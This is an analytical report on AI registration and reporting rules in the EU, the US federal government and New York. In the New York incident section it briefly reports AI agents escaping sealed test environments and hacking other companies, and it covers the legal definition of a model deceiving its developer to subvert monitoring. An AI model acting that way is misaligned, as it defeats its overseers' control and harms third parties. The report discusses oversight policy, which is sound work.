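In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to stop requiring registration for systems that providers judge not to be high-risk. The proposal was part of its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a package of amendments meant to cut the cost of complying with the Act.

The Commission argued that these systems pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, so requiring companies to register them was a disproportionate burden. It also pointed out that a provider would still have to write down its reasons for considering a system exempt before selling it, and that national authorities could ask to see them.

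The burden turns out to be tiny on the Commission's own figures. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) starts with the 222,750 companies in the EU that have at least ten employees and use AI. It assumes that a third of them also develop AI, that 10% of those make systems in the high-risk areas, and that at most 20% of those could claim the exemption. That leaves 1,485 companies. Each would spend two and a half hours on registration at €40 an hour:

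222,750 × 1/3 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 2.5 × €40 = €148,500 a year

The staff document estimated that all the AI amendments together would save between €297.2 million and €433.2 million a year. Abolishing this registration would have accounted for at most 0.05% of those savings.

The estimate is rough and could be too low or too high. It leaves out foreign providers and companies with fewer than ten employees, and it allows €100 per company even if a company has a dozen systems to register. But it also treats the cost as recurring every year, although much of the work is done only once. The share of AI developers in the high-risk areas is also a guess, and the staff document gives a range of 5% to 15%. Even if the true cost were ten times the estimate, it would be only about €1.5 million.

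So the case for deletion had to rest mainly on the principle that a company should not have to report a product that the law does not consider risky. But the provider judges its own product, and it saves a great deal of work if it decides that the product is not risky. A national authority can ask for the written assessment only if it knows that the system exists. Without registration, it would probably learn of a wrongly exempted hiring tool from a complaint, after the tool had rejected people.

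The wider package had supporters and critics outside the institutions, though their general arguments were not specifically about registration. The industry group EAIF's *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025) asked legislators to remove or narrow provisions "that add burden without safety gain". The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) objected that the Commission had presented substantive changes as technical ones, without fully assessing their effects, and that its savings estimates were simplistic and one-sided. That criticism fits the registration proposal well, because the staff document estimated the monetary value of the hours companies would save but not of what authorities and the public would lose.

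Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, kept the duty. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that Parliament adopted the amended text on June 16, 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The vote covered the whole package, so it does not show how many members cared about registration. The result was Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on July 27. Its recital 22, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, calls registration of these systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but accepts that it should be simpler.

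The simplification deletes two items from the entry: a short summary of why the provider considers the system exempt, and the list of member states where the system is available. The provider still has to name the exemption it relies on.

This is a reasonable compromise for national authorities, who can find the system, see that its maker calls it a preparatory tool, and request the full assessment if the description looks doubtful. Losing the list of countries is a nuisance, because an official in Lisbon can no longer pick out the exempt systems on sale in Portugal. The public loses more, because journalists and researchers have no right to request the assessment, and the deleted summary was the only explanation they could count on seeing. The summary was also probably one of the easier items to supply, since the provider has to write the full assessment anyway.

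The Commission justified not doing an impact assessment by saying there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. Keeping the register with fewer fields was an option it could have compared, and that option became law.

### The new dates for high-risk systems

The same regulation postponed the main duties for high-risk systems because the technical standards companies need for compliance were late. The Commission had wanted their start date to depend on when standards and other support became available, with a final deadline in case they never did. Legislators chose fixed dates instead.

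| Type of system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for the sensitive purposes in Annex III | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products under Annex I | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The delays are 16 and 12 months, at the lower end of the 12 to 24 months that EAIF had requested. They do not affect the notification of general-purpose models, which a different chapter of the Act covers.

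The effect on the database is less clear. The amendment postpones the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems but does not mention the fifth, which contains the registration duty in Article 49. Read alone, Article 49 has therefore applied since August 2, 2026. But the first section contains both the rules that decide which systems are high-risk and the clause that requires providers of exempt systems to register. A provider can hardly register a system as high-risk before the classification rules apply, so the better reading is that compulsory registration starts in December 2027.

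Even then, the database will fill slowly. The high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market before the new date only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and users must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A credit-scoring program that a company began selling to banks in 2025 and never significantly redesigns may never appear in the database.

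## US federal reporting of training runs, from the 2023 order to current bills

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which was in force for less than fifteen months, required companies to report training runs that were planned or under way. The requirement applied whether or not the company meant to release the model, so a developer could not delay its report by describing the run as research, which it arguably can do under the EU's AI Act.

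### What the order asked for

Section 4.2 of the 2023 order directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that could, for example, make it much easier for a non-expert to produce a biological weapon. Companies had to report their ongoing and planned training, who held the model's weights, how they protected the training and the weights from attack, and the results of red-team tests.

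Anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. Officials could have used these reports to check whether developers were disclosing their training runs. If a cluster was big enough for a frontier run but no run had been reported, an official could have asked the owner who was using it. However, a list of locations could also make sabotage easier, which is why McKernon and colleagues left it out of their design.

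Congress had passed no law on AI reporting, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on the industries that supply national defence. The Act lets the president demand reports and inspect records, including to study whether US industry can meet defence needs. The order used this power only to collect information, and companies did not have to wait for approval after reporting a run.

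The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, noted that the order took its reporting power from a defence law, though it was driven by worries such as discrimination and job losses. Commerce later tied each of its reporting questions to a military need. For example, red-team results would help the government judge whether arms makers could rely on a model and what a hostile state or terrorist group might do with it. A defence law is a reasonable basis for the reporting duties, whether or not it suits the rest of the order.

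### The quarterly system Commerce proposed

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, proposed a permanent reporting system in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024). It would have covered US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organisations formed under US law, including universities and foreign branches. It would not have covered a Chinese company training a model in China.

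A company had to report once it carried out a training run above the order's compute threshold, acquired a cluster above the hardware threshold, or planned to do either within six months. The company first sent BIS a short email, and BIS replied with detailed questions.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify BIS of runs and clusters | January 15, April 15, July 15 and October 15 |
| Answer the first set of questions | 30 days |
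| Complete an incomplete notification or answer | 14 days, repeated until complete |
| Answer requests for clarification | 7 days, with extensions on request |
| Confirm that there is nothing to report | Each quarter for the next seven quarters |

A company that planned well ahead would have given at least three months' notice. For a run starting on June 1, it would have notified BIS on January 15 and answered the first questions by about the end of February. The system would have given less warning of runs decided on suddenly. A company that decided on January 20 to train a model from February 1 to April 10 would not have had to report the run until April 15, after it had ended.

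BIS had to ask about the subjects listed in the order but could add others. This was an advantage over a fixed form, because officials could have asked about a new training method or a surprising ability in the next round without rewriting the rule. The rule also named the red-team results officials wanted most, on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and models that copy themselves, but it did not require companies to run any of these tests.

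The email trigger depended only on computing power, so a company could not avoid notifying by arguing that its model was harmless. In the EU, providers can try to make that argument after they notify. The US rule defined training to include fine-tuning, but it applied the threshold to a training run and left unclear whether later rounds counted as part of the same run. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations in pre-training and 3 × 10^25 in a later round of reinforcement learning could have argued that these were two runs, neither large enough to report.

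BIS estimated that new respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports, and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. If 15 companies reported, each would spend about 333 hours, or two months of one employee's time. An agency has reason to keep its estimates low, but even several times as many hours would be a small burden for a company that can afford a frontier run. McKernon and colleagues' objection to quarterly reports therefore looks weak here, especially since a company with no changes could have told BIS so.

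The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, wanted the system to go further. Its submission, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), asked for a confidential channel for employees, a registry of large collections of chips, and fuller quarterly reports to give officials a truer picture of red-teaming and safety practices. The employee channel would have addressed an obvious weakness, since nearly everything BIS received would have come from company management.

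The rule set no safety or reliability standards, although the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced it by calling the information vital for ensuring that the technologies "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability". If a company had reported that its model could design a pathogen, BIS could have warned other parts of the government, but the rule would have given it no power to delay the training run or the release.

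### One survey and no final rule

Commerce collected one round of information through a mandatory survey, which BIS issued on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop models covered by the order. The survey reached only developers that officials already knew about, whereas the proposed rule would have required unknown developers to report themselves.

The Defense Production Act keeps the answers confidential, and BIS did not publish the number of companies that replied. Its estimate of "zero to 15" is strangely wide for an office that had surveyed the industry less than eight months earlier. BIS may have kept the range vague to protect the answers. BIS also said the compute threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use", so officials probably learned more from the survey about plans and hardware than about finished frontier models.

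The comment period on the rule closed on October 11, 2024, and AGORA (2024) still listed it as a proposal in mid-November. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day in office, January 20, 2025. Commerce never finalised the rule, and the quarterly notifications never began. No evidence shows whether companies would have reported their plans on time, or whether BIS could have turned the answers into useful warnings.

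Commerce's authority to run such surveys came from an older presidential order, which still stood after Trump rescinded the 2023 order. A later administration could therefore send out a new survey without waiting for Congress, as long as the Defense Production Act remains in force. The arrangement is fragile, though, because any president can end it as quickly as Trump did.

### Bills that would put a duty in statute

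An act of Congress would be harder to undo. The three most relevant proposals differ in what they would have developers do.

| | Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | FRONTIER Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Licensing, with registration | Compulsory testing | Registry of developers, with risk reports and audits |
| Trigger | Advanced models, with no compute figure | A compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations, plus revenue and spending tests |
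| What developers provide | Registration with the licensing body | The model for testing; code, weights and training data on request | Company details, owners and contacts; regular summaries of risk from internal use |
| Authority | A new independent oversight body | Department of Energy | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Penalty | No amount set | At least $1 million a day | $10,000 a day for registry breaches; up to $1 million a day for each breach of the reporting duties |
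| Status | An outline, not a bill | In a Senate committee since September 2025 | In House committees in September 2026 |

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal turned from licensing to testing in their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers above the threshold would have to submit their models to the government before putting them on the market. PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* adds that the department could ask for code, weights and training data.

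The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up the programme. Legisletter's *S. 2938* explains that the department would also have to send Congress a plan for a permanent system within 360 days and update it at least once a year. The programme would end after seven years unless lawmakers renewed it. It would cover a very wide range of harms, because the bill counts serious damage to labour markets, economic competition or civil liberties as an "adverse AI incident". A team testing for all of these might have less time to test for the cyber and biological abilities that officials most need to know about early.

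### The FRONTIER Act's registry

The proposal in Congress closest to a federal registry is section 4(k) of the House *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward in July. It would bar a "large frontier developer" from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model unless the developer has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. As in New York, the wording resembles a licence, but the section gives officials no power to refuse a complete statement.

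The bill defines a developer as large if, over the previous 36 months, its corporate group had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This test would cover a heavily funded laboratory with modest sales, which New York's revenue test would miss. A laboratory with no sales would still be exempt, however much it spent. Companies would check their status on the first day of every month, so a fast-growing company would be covered sooner than in New York. Once covered, it would have 90 days to file.

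The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. This is a serious flaw because officials could not extend the requirements to the developer of an efficient but dangerous model below the compute threshold until Congress changed the law.

The statement would list the company's names and addresses, three contacts, and its owners, including those with as little as 5% of a private company. The Under Secretary would publish a list of the companies that had filed, without the contact details. Developers would renew the statement every year, and sooner if the information changed materially or a frontier model changed owners. They would not have to name their models or report training runs, so a company that trained five new frontier models in a year could file the same statement again.

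Section 4(g) would do more for early warning. At least every three months, or on another agreed schedule, large developers would send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and the Under Secretary would have to review it. Officials could learn of a dangerous ability while only the company's staff were using the model, but not while it was still in training. The 2024 rule would have covered training, so the two designs would complement each other.

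The bill would also require large developers to have an independent audit each year of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the government. This organisation would have access to unredacted records and would report to the Under Secretary at least every six months. The bill would not require models to be licensed.

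The power to stop a model is separate from the registry. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new finding. A developer could challenge the order at a hearing where the Secretary would have to justify it. This seems better than letting officials use a registration form to cause delay, because the Secretary would have to state reasons and the decision could go to court.

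The FRONTIER Act's prospects are uncertain. It is pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the Science Committee is also due to consider it (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. By mid-September, no AI bill had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act would also block new state rules on the same subjects, which gives its opponents another reason to resist it.

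Other proposals from 2026 would require disclosure or give the government control over releases. *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a June bill that would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators discussed a power to block unsafe models, which is closer to licensing than a reporting requirement is. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026), published ten days later, describes a measure under which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure by certain AI companies.

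### Voluntary access and export controls in 2026

While these bills were pending, the Trump administration built a different system. Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, directs national security agencies to create a classified benchmark for AI models' cyber capabilities. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that developers may then ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for the government's framework. If it does, they can give officials access up to 30 days before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes this as voluntary oversight that stops short of formal licensing or required preclearance.

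On June 12 the Commerce Department went further, using export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called this a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. The models returned on July 1. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on June 26 that, under government pressure, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted.

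Several commentators concluded that the system was voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a de facto preapproval regime, and in October Lawfare, a legal publication, used the phrase "de facto AI model licensing system" in the title of an analysis. The order does not create a licence in the strict sense, because it does not prohibit releasing a model without approval. But a company that has seen a competitor lose its main product overnight has a strong reason to consult officials before a launch.

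Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* offers another explanation. The administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic for almost a year over military uses of the company's models, and may have used export controls to punish it. That may be part of the reason, but it does not explain the limits on OpenAI two weeks later. Two cases in one month are still weak evidence of how the system treats every developer.

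The rules are hard to examine. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that the administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. In November, The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release information about it. A developer outside the small group in regular contact with the government cannot know what would lead officials to block its model.

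### Reporting how AI builds AI

In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, proposes that developers be required to tell the government regularly how far they have automated their own research. Other registries hardly cover this subject. The group set out the details in August. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on the proposal on October 26 in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, as a federal task force worked out the government's relationship with developers.

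The August blueprint covers companies that have started a training run of at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It has no revenue test, so it would include a laboratory with no product. The filings are modeled on US securities law, which requires listed companies to report every quarter and promptly disclose major events in between. Developers would file quarterly, and again within four business days of discovering a material change in the share of their research done by AI.

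The main figures would be ones an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power that AI systems use for autonomous research and the share of their work that a person reviews. Suppose a company reported that the computing share rose from 20% to 50% in one quarter, while the share under human review fell from 30% to 5%. Officials would know that development might be about to speed up and that the company's staff were checking less of it, though they would not know what the next model could do.

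Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that this information is urgent because automated research could speed up progress in every dangerous field, faster than the government can review it. Human oversight also tends to shrink as automation grows. The group adds that the filings would help settle whether AI that improves AI leads to runaway progress or soon stalls. Companies now hold most of the evidence on this question and have reasons to keep it private.

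The measures would need careful definitions. A company could use half its research computing for routine experiments started by an AI agent and report a high share despite little real automation. Another could get a major breakthrough from a few hours of an agent's work while reporting only a small share. The blueprint would leave the measurement rules to the regulator, penalise knowingly false statements and protect companies that correct honest mistakes. It would not penalise companies for a truthful disclosure alone, which matters because officials most need to receive the most alarming filings.

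### Whether access can replace a record

With early access to a model, a government team can run its own classified tests instead of relying on reports of what the developer chose to measure. For deciding whether a particular model is safe to release, 30 days of access is probably more useful than years of quarterly emails. The limits on GPT-5.6 also show that officials can influence a launch before it happens.

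The small number of frontier companies is a fairly strong argument that the government does not need the FRONTIER Act's list of names and addresses. BIS counted at most 15 such companies in 2024, and federal officials surely know how to contact the largest ones. The argument is much weaker against registering planned training runs, which officials cannot learn about just by knowing whom to contact.

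The June framework also applies late in a model's development and is narrow in scope. Developers decide whether to submit a model and usually have no reason to do so until it nears release, so a model kept for internal research may never be submitted. The benchmark measures cyber capabilities, so the framework could miss a model that is unremarkable at hacking but very good at designing pathogens. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

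Testing models individually also makes trends harder to see. If the 2024 rule had been in force, officials could have compared each company's plans with the previous quarter's and noticed a sudden increase in large runs. The agencies may keep good records of the models they test, but those records would omit any model that nobody submitted. In December 2026, an official who wanted to know how many frontier training runs were under way in the United States would have to ask each company, and no standing federal rule would require them to answer.

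## New York's registry of large frontier developers and the other state laws

New York has opened its own registry while Congress considers a federal one. Section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, part of the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. From then on, the ban on unregistered large developers applies, and large developers must pay a share of the regulator's costs. The regulator is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

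### What a company has to file

Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a company gives a short statement listing its three contacts, every name under which it does business, and the addresses of its headquarters and each of its New York offices.

A private developer must list in its registry entry everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of it, and everyone who held such a stake in the past five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the developer lists only owners of 50% or more. A foreign government's investment fund with a 6% stake would therefore appear in a private developer's entry but not in a publicly traded developer's.

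The statement doesn't name a company's models or give their compute or capabilities, so officials can't tell from it how many frontier models the company has.

Companies must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if its information changes materially or a frontier model changes owners. DIGIT would find the ownership rule hard to enforce because its registry does not list individual models. Finishing a much more capable model does not trigger a renewal.

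DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without naming their contact persons. The law does not settle whether the list should also name their owners, so DIGIT could presumably include them.

The law covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, wherever the company is based. Deploying means making a model available to a third party, so a California developer with customers in New York has to file. The law exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. It also exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium.

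### The reports that say something about models

Other parts of the RAISE Act require more substantive filings. Under the amending bill, DIGIT receives two kinds of report in addition to the disclosure statement.

| Filing | Who files | When | What DIGIT learns about models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement | Large frontier developers | From January 1, 2027, then at least every two years | Nothing |
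| Summary of internal-use risk | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | Catastrophic risks the company has assessed in models that it uses itself |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours | What happened, and whether it involved internal use |

The quarterly summaries, like those in the FRONTIER Act, are the most promising of these for early warning. They concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading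 the control of its developer or user.

How much a summary contains depends on the company. The law requires a summary of "any assessment" of internal-use risk, but does not specify how often a company must assess that risk or which tests it must run. Each large developer must publish a safety framework describing how it assesses these risks, and must follow it. A company that promised thorough tests every quarter would have much more to summarise than one that promised a single annual review, which might have little to send DIGIT for the other three quarters.

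A second problem is that the whole article applies only to frontier models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. If a company trains a model in Texas and only its engineers in San Francisco use it, a literal reading would not require the company to give DIGIT a summary for that model, even if the company is registered and sells an older model to New Yorkers. The law would cover the new model once staff in a New York office started using it or the company released it there. DIGIT may read the clause more broadly, but a company that wanted to avoid disclosing a model would have a reasonable argument for the literal reading.

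### Which incidents count

The 72-hour deadline is strict, but the definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow. It includes theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. All of these require harm to have already occurred. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under this definition.

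The remaining kind of incident is more useful as a warning because developers must report it even if it causes no harm. It occurs when a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers don't have to report such behaviour if it occurred in an evaluation designed to provoke it.

Recent events show how much this wording could matter. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) mentions several cases in which AI agents broke out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. If nobody is injured in such a case and the damage is well below $1 billion, the developer would have to report it only if the agent had deceived the developer and the incident showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. A lawyer could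 argue that an agent that merely found a hole in the test environment had deceived nobody. Officials would probably want to hear about this kind of case most, but they might learn of it from the press instead of the developer.

An incident report can also be very brief. DIGIT's form must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use. The required items do not include the model's name or its training compute. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

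Members of the public, including developers' employees and customers, can also report incidents. DIGIT must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

### What DIGIT could require by rule

DIGIT could fill many of these gaps without new legislation. Section 1428 requires the disclosure statement to contain "all the information required by the office", in the form the office prescribes. Section 1429 lets DIGIT adopt rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements that would serve safety and transparency, such as providing information after an incident and sending safety frameworks to the office. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement authority as broad.

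If DIGIT adopted a short rule asking each company to list its frontier models, including those in training, with a compute estimate and the date each run began, the state would have most of what the 2023 US order tried to collect on training runs. Companies already have this information, so reporting it would take little extra work.

A company might challenge such a rule. Under Section 1429, DIGIT "may consider" additional reporting requirements, which is weaker than saying it may impose them. A challenger could also cite the law's history. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025, she complained in her memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine, and the amendments she signed on March 27, 2026 brought the act closer to California's law. However, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier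 AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, finds that other provisions depart markedly from California's, so the legislature evidently did not mean to copy California in everything. It looks fairly safe for the office to ask for model names in a statement whose contents the law lets it decide, but a requirement for new safety tests would be much harder to defend.

### What it costs not to register

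After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file the statement or to correct false information in it. For a full year:

$1,000 × 365 = $365,000

That penalty is about 0.07% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million registration threshold, and less than 0.004% for a company with revenue of $10 billion. McKernon and colleagues wanted fines set as a percentage of revenue, which would make them rise with a company's size.

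The company also owes any unpaid assessments. The department divides the cost of running the scheme among large frontier developers "in pro rata shares", but the law does not specify whether those shares are equal or based on size. If the scheme cost $5 million a year and ten companies split it equally, each would pay $500,000. That is more than a year of daily fines, so a company that owed only the fines could save money by staying off the register.

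The attorney general can sue for larger penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply when a large developer fails to publish or transmit a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited false or misleading statement, or breaks its own safety framework. It is uncertain whether they also apply to a missing registration, because the penalty clause covers documents that a company must publish or "transmit", while companies "file" the disclosure statement. If a court treats filing as transmitting, a company that stayed unregistered for a year could owe up to $1.365 million (about 0.27% of $500 million in revenue) plus assessments.

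None of these sums is large for a leading laboratory. The public list may put more pressure on it, since customers and journalists will be able to see that a well-known company is missing. Paying the fine does not make it lawful to keep operating without a statement. The act leaves remedies under other laws intact, so the state may have further options against a company that refused to file one.

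Smaller frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but the act lets the attorney general seek penalties only from large ones. A frontier developer with $300 million in revenue, for example, would break the law by hiding an incident but would face no penalty under the act.

### The opening of the registry

New York has had little time to prepare. DIGIT got its first full-time employee in September 2026, when Hochul named as deputy director Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company. The registration portal opened on November 10, less than eight weeks before the January 1 deadline.

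On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) unit, which will enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. EconoTimes reported that James had chosen Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, to lead it and that hiring was under way. ASSET will therefore bring the court cases, while DIGIT runs the registry and imposes the daily fines.

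Hochul also launched a research centre at the state university in Binghamton, with $55 million in donations and capital funding. It will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). This could partly make up for DIGIT's lack of technical staff, but the act gives neither body the right to test unreleased models.

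No registrants were known in the first days. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) noted on November 12 that the portal required a login and that the state had not named any company that had registered or that the law covers. The duty to publish a list also begins on January 1, so the lack of names does not show whether companies are cooperating. There is no public sign yet of a rule that adds to what the statement must contain. A spokesperson declined to give TechCrunch, Chip Dispatch's source, specifics on how the state would act against companies that fail to register.

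StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second version of New York's law that would give regulators more authority to scrutinise model development, require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and possibly limit the computing resources that AI companies use. Scrutinising models during development would address the registry's largest gap, though limits on computing would go well beyond registration.

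### What California and Illinois receive without a registry

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives the state substantial information about developers without requiring them to register. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two states require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. Developers report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and large ones also send it regular summaries of risk from internal use of their models. California's law also protects whistleblowers.

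The states' reporting requirements differ mainly in their deadlines. Once a company determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, it has three days to report it to New York and 15 days to report it to California. The states could narrow that gap by sharing reports with each other. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel.

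Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. Chip Dispatch reports that its requirements are similar but that it adds independent audits of developers' compliance. An audit is far more useful than a list of addresses for checking a company's account of itself. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, groups the three laws together as oversight based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for such a fast-changing technology. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks that includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

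Nearly everything New York will learn about models comes from duties that other states impose without a registry. The registry does help the state notice when a developer fails to report. If ten companies have registered and DIGIT receives nine quarterly summaries, it knows which company to call. An office without such a list has to work out which companies owe it a summary, and it may assume that a missing one means nothing has happened. This is a real benefit, but a diligent official could assemble much the same list from the news.

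### The threat of federal pre-emption

New York's registry may not last, because the Trump administration and several members of Congress want federal law to override state AI rules. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called pre-emption. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI rules about a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that are inconsistent with federal policy.

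An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. The task force would have to persuade a court that existing federal law or the Constitution invalidates the state law, and Congress has passed no frontier AI law that obviously conflicts with New York's. The order did not stop other states from regulating AI either. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June, six months after the president's warning, that states were regulating AI more. In September, a White House official told Spangler that a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation.

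Congress could override state laws, which the order cannot do. In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* places the draft within weeks of the Illinois legislature passing its own frontier bill. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) explained in an FAQ that the draft would override laws that "specifically regulate AI model development", such as a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. New York's safety frameworks and risk summaries fit that description better than its registry, which collects information about owners and addresses. But the registry law forbids unregistered companies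 to develop models, so a court could easily decide that it also regulates model development.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that their revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, would still pre-empt state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations. However, state attorneys general who opt in could enforce the federal rules alongside the US attorney general, according to a summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. The Senate draft that Stan described in September would also override state AI laws.

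Supporters of pre-emption want one standard instead of fifty, as Representative Scott Peters argued in a statement from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte. This argument has some force for incident reports, because a company in the middle of an emergency would face a 72-hour deadline in one state and a 15-day deadline in another. But it is weak for registration, because giving the same names and addresses to even a dozen states would be a very small burden for a large company.

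New York's law already has a milder way to avoid duplication. DIGIT can designate a federal incident-reporting rule at least substantially equivalent to its own. Developers could then follow the federal rule and send New York copies of their reports. The provision does not cover registration or the quarterly summaries.

By early December 2026, Congress had not pre-empted state AI laws. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections but sees a chance of a federal standard and tougher oversight.

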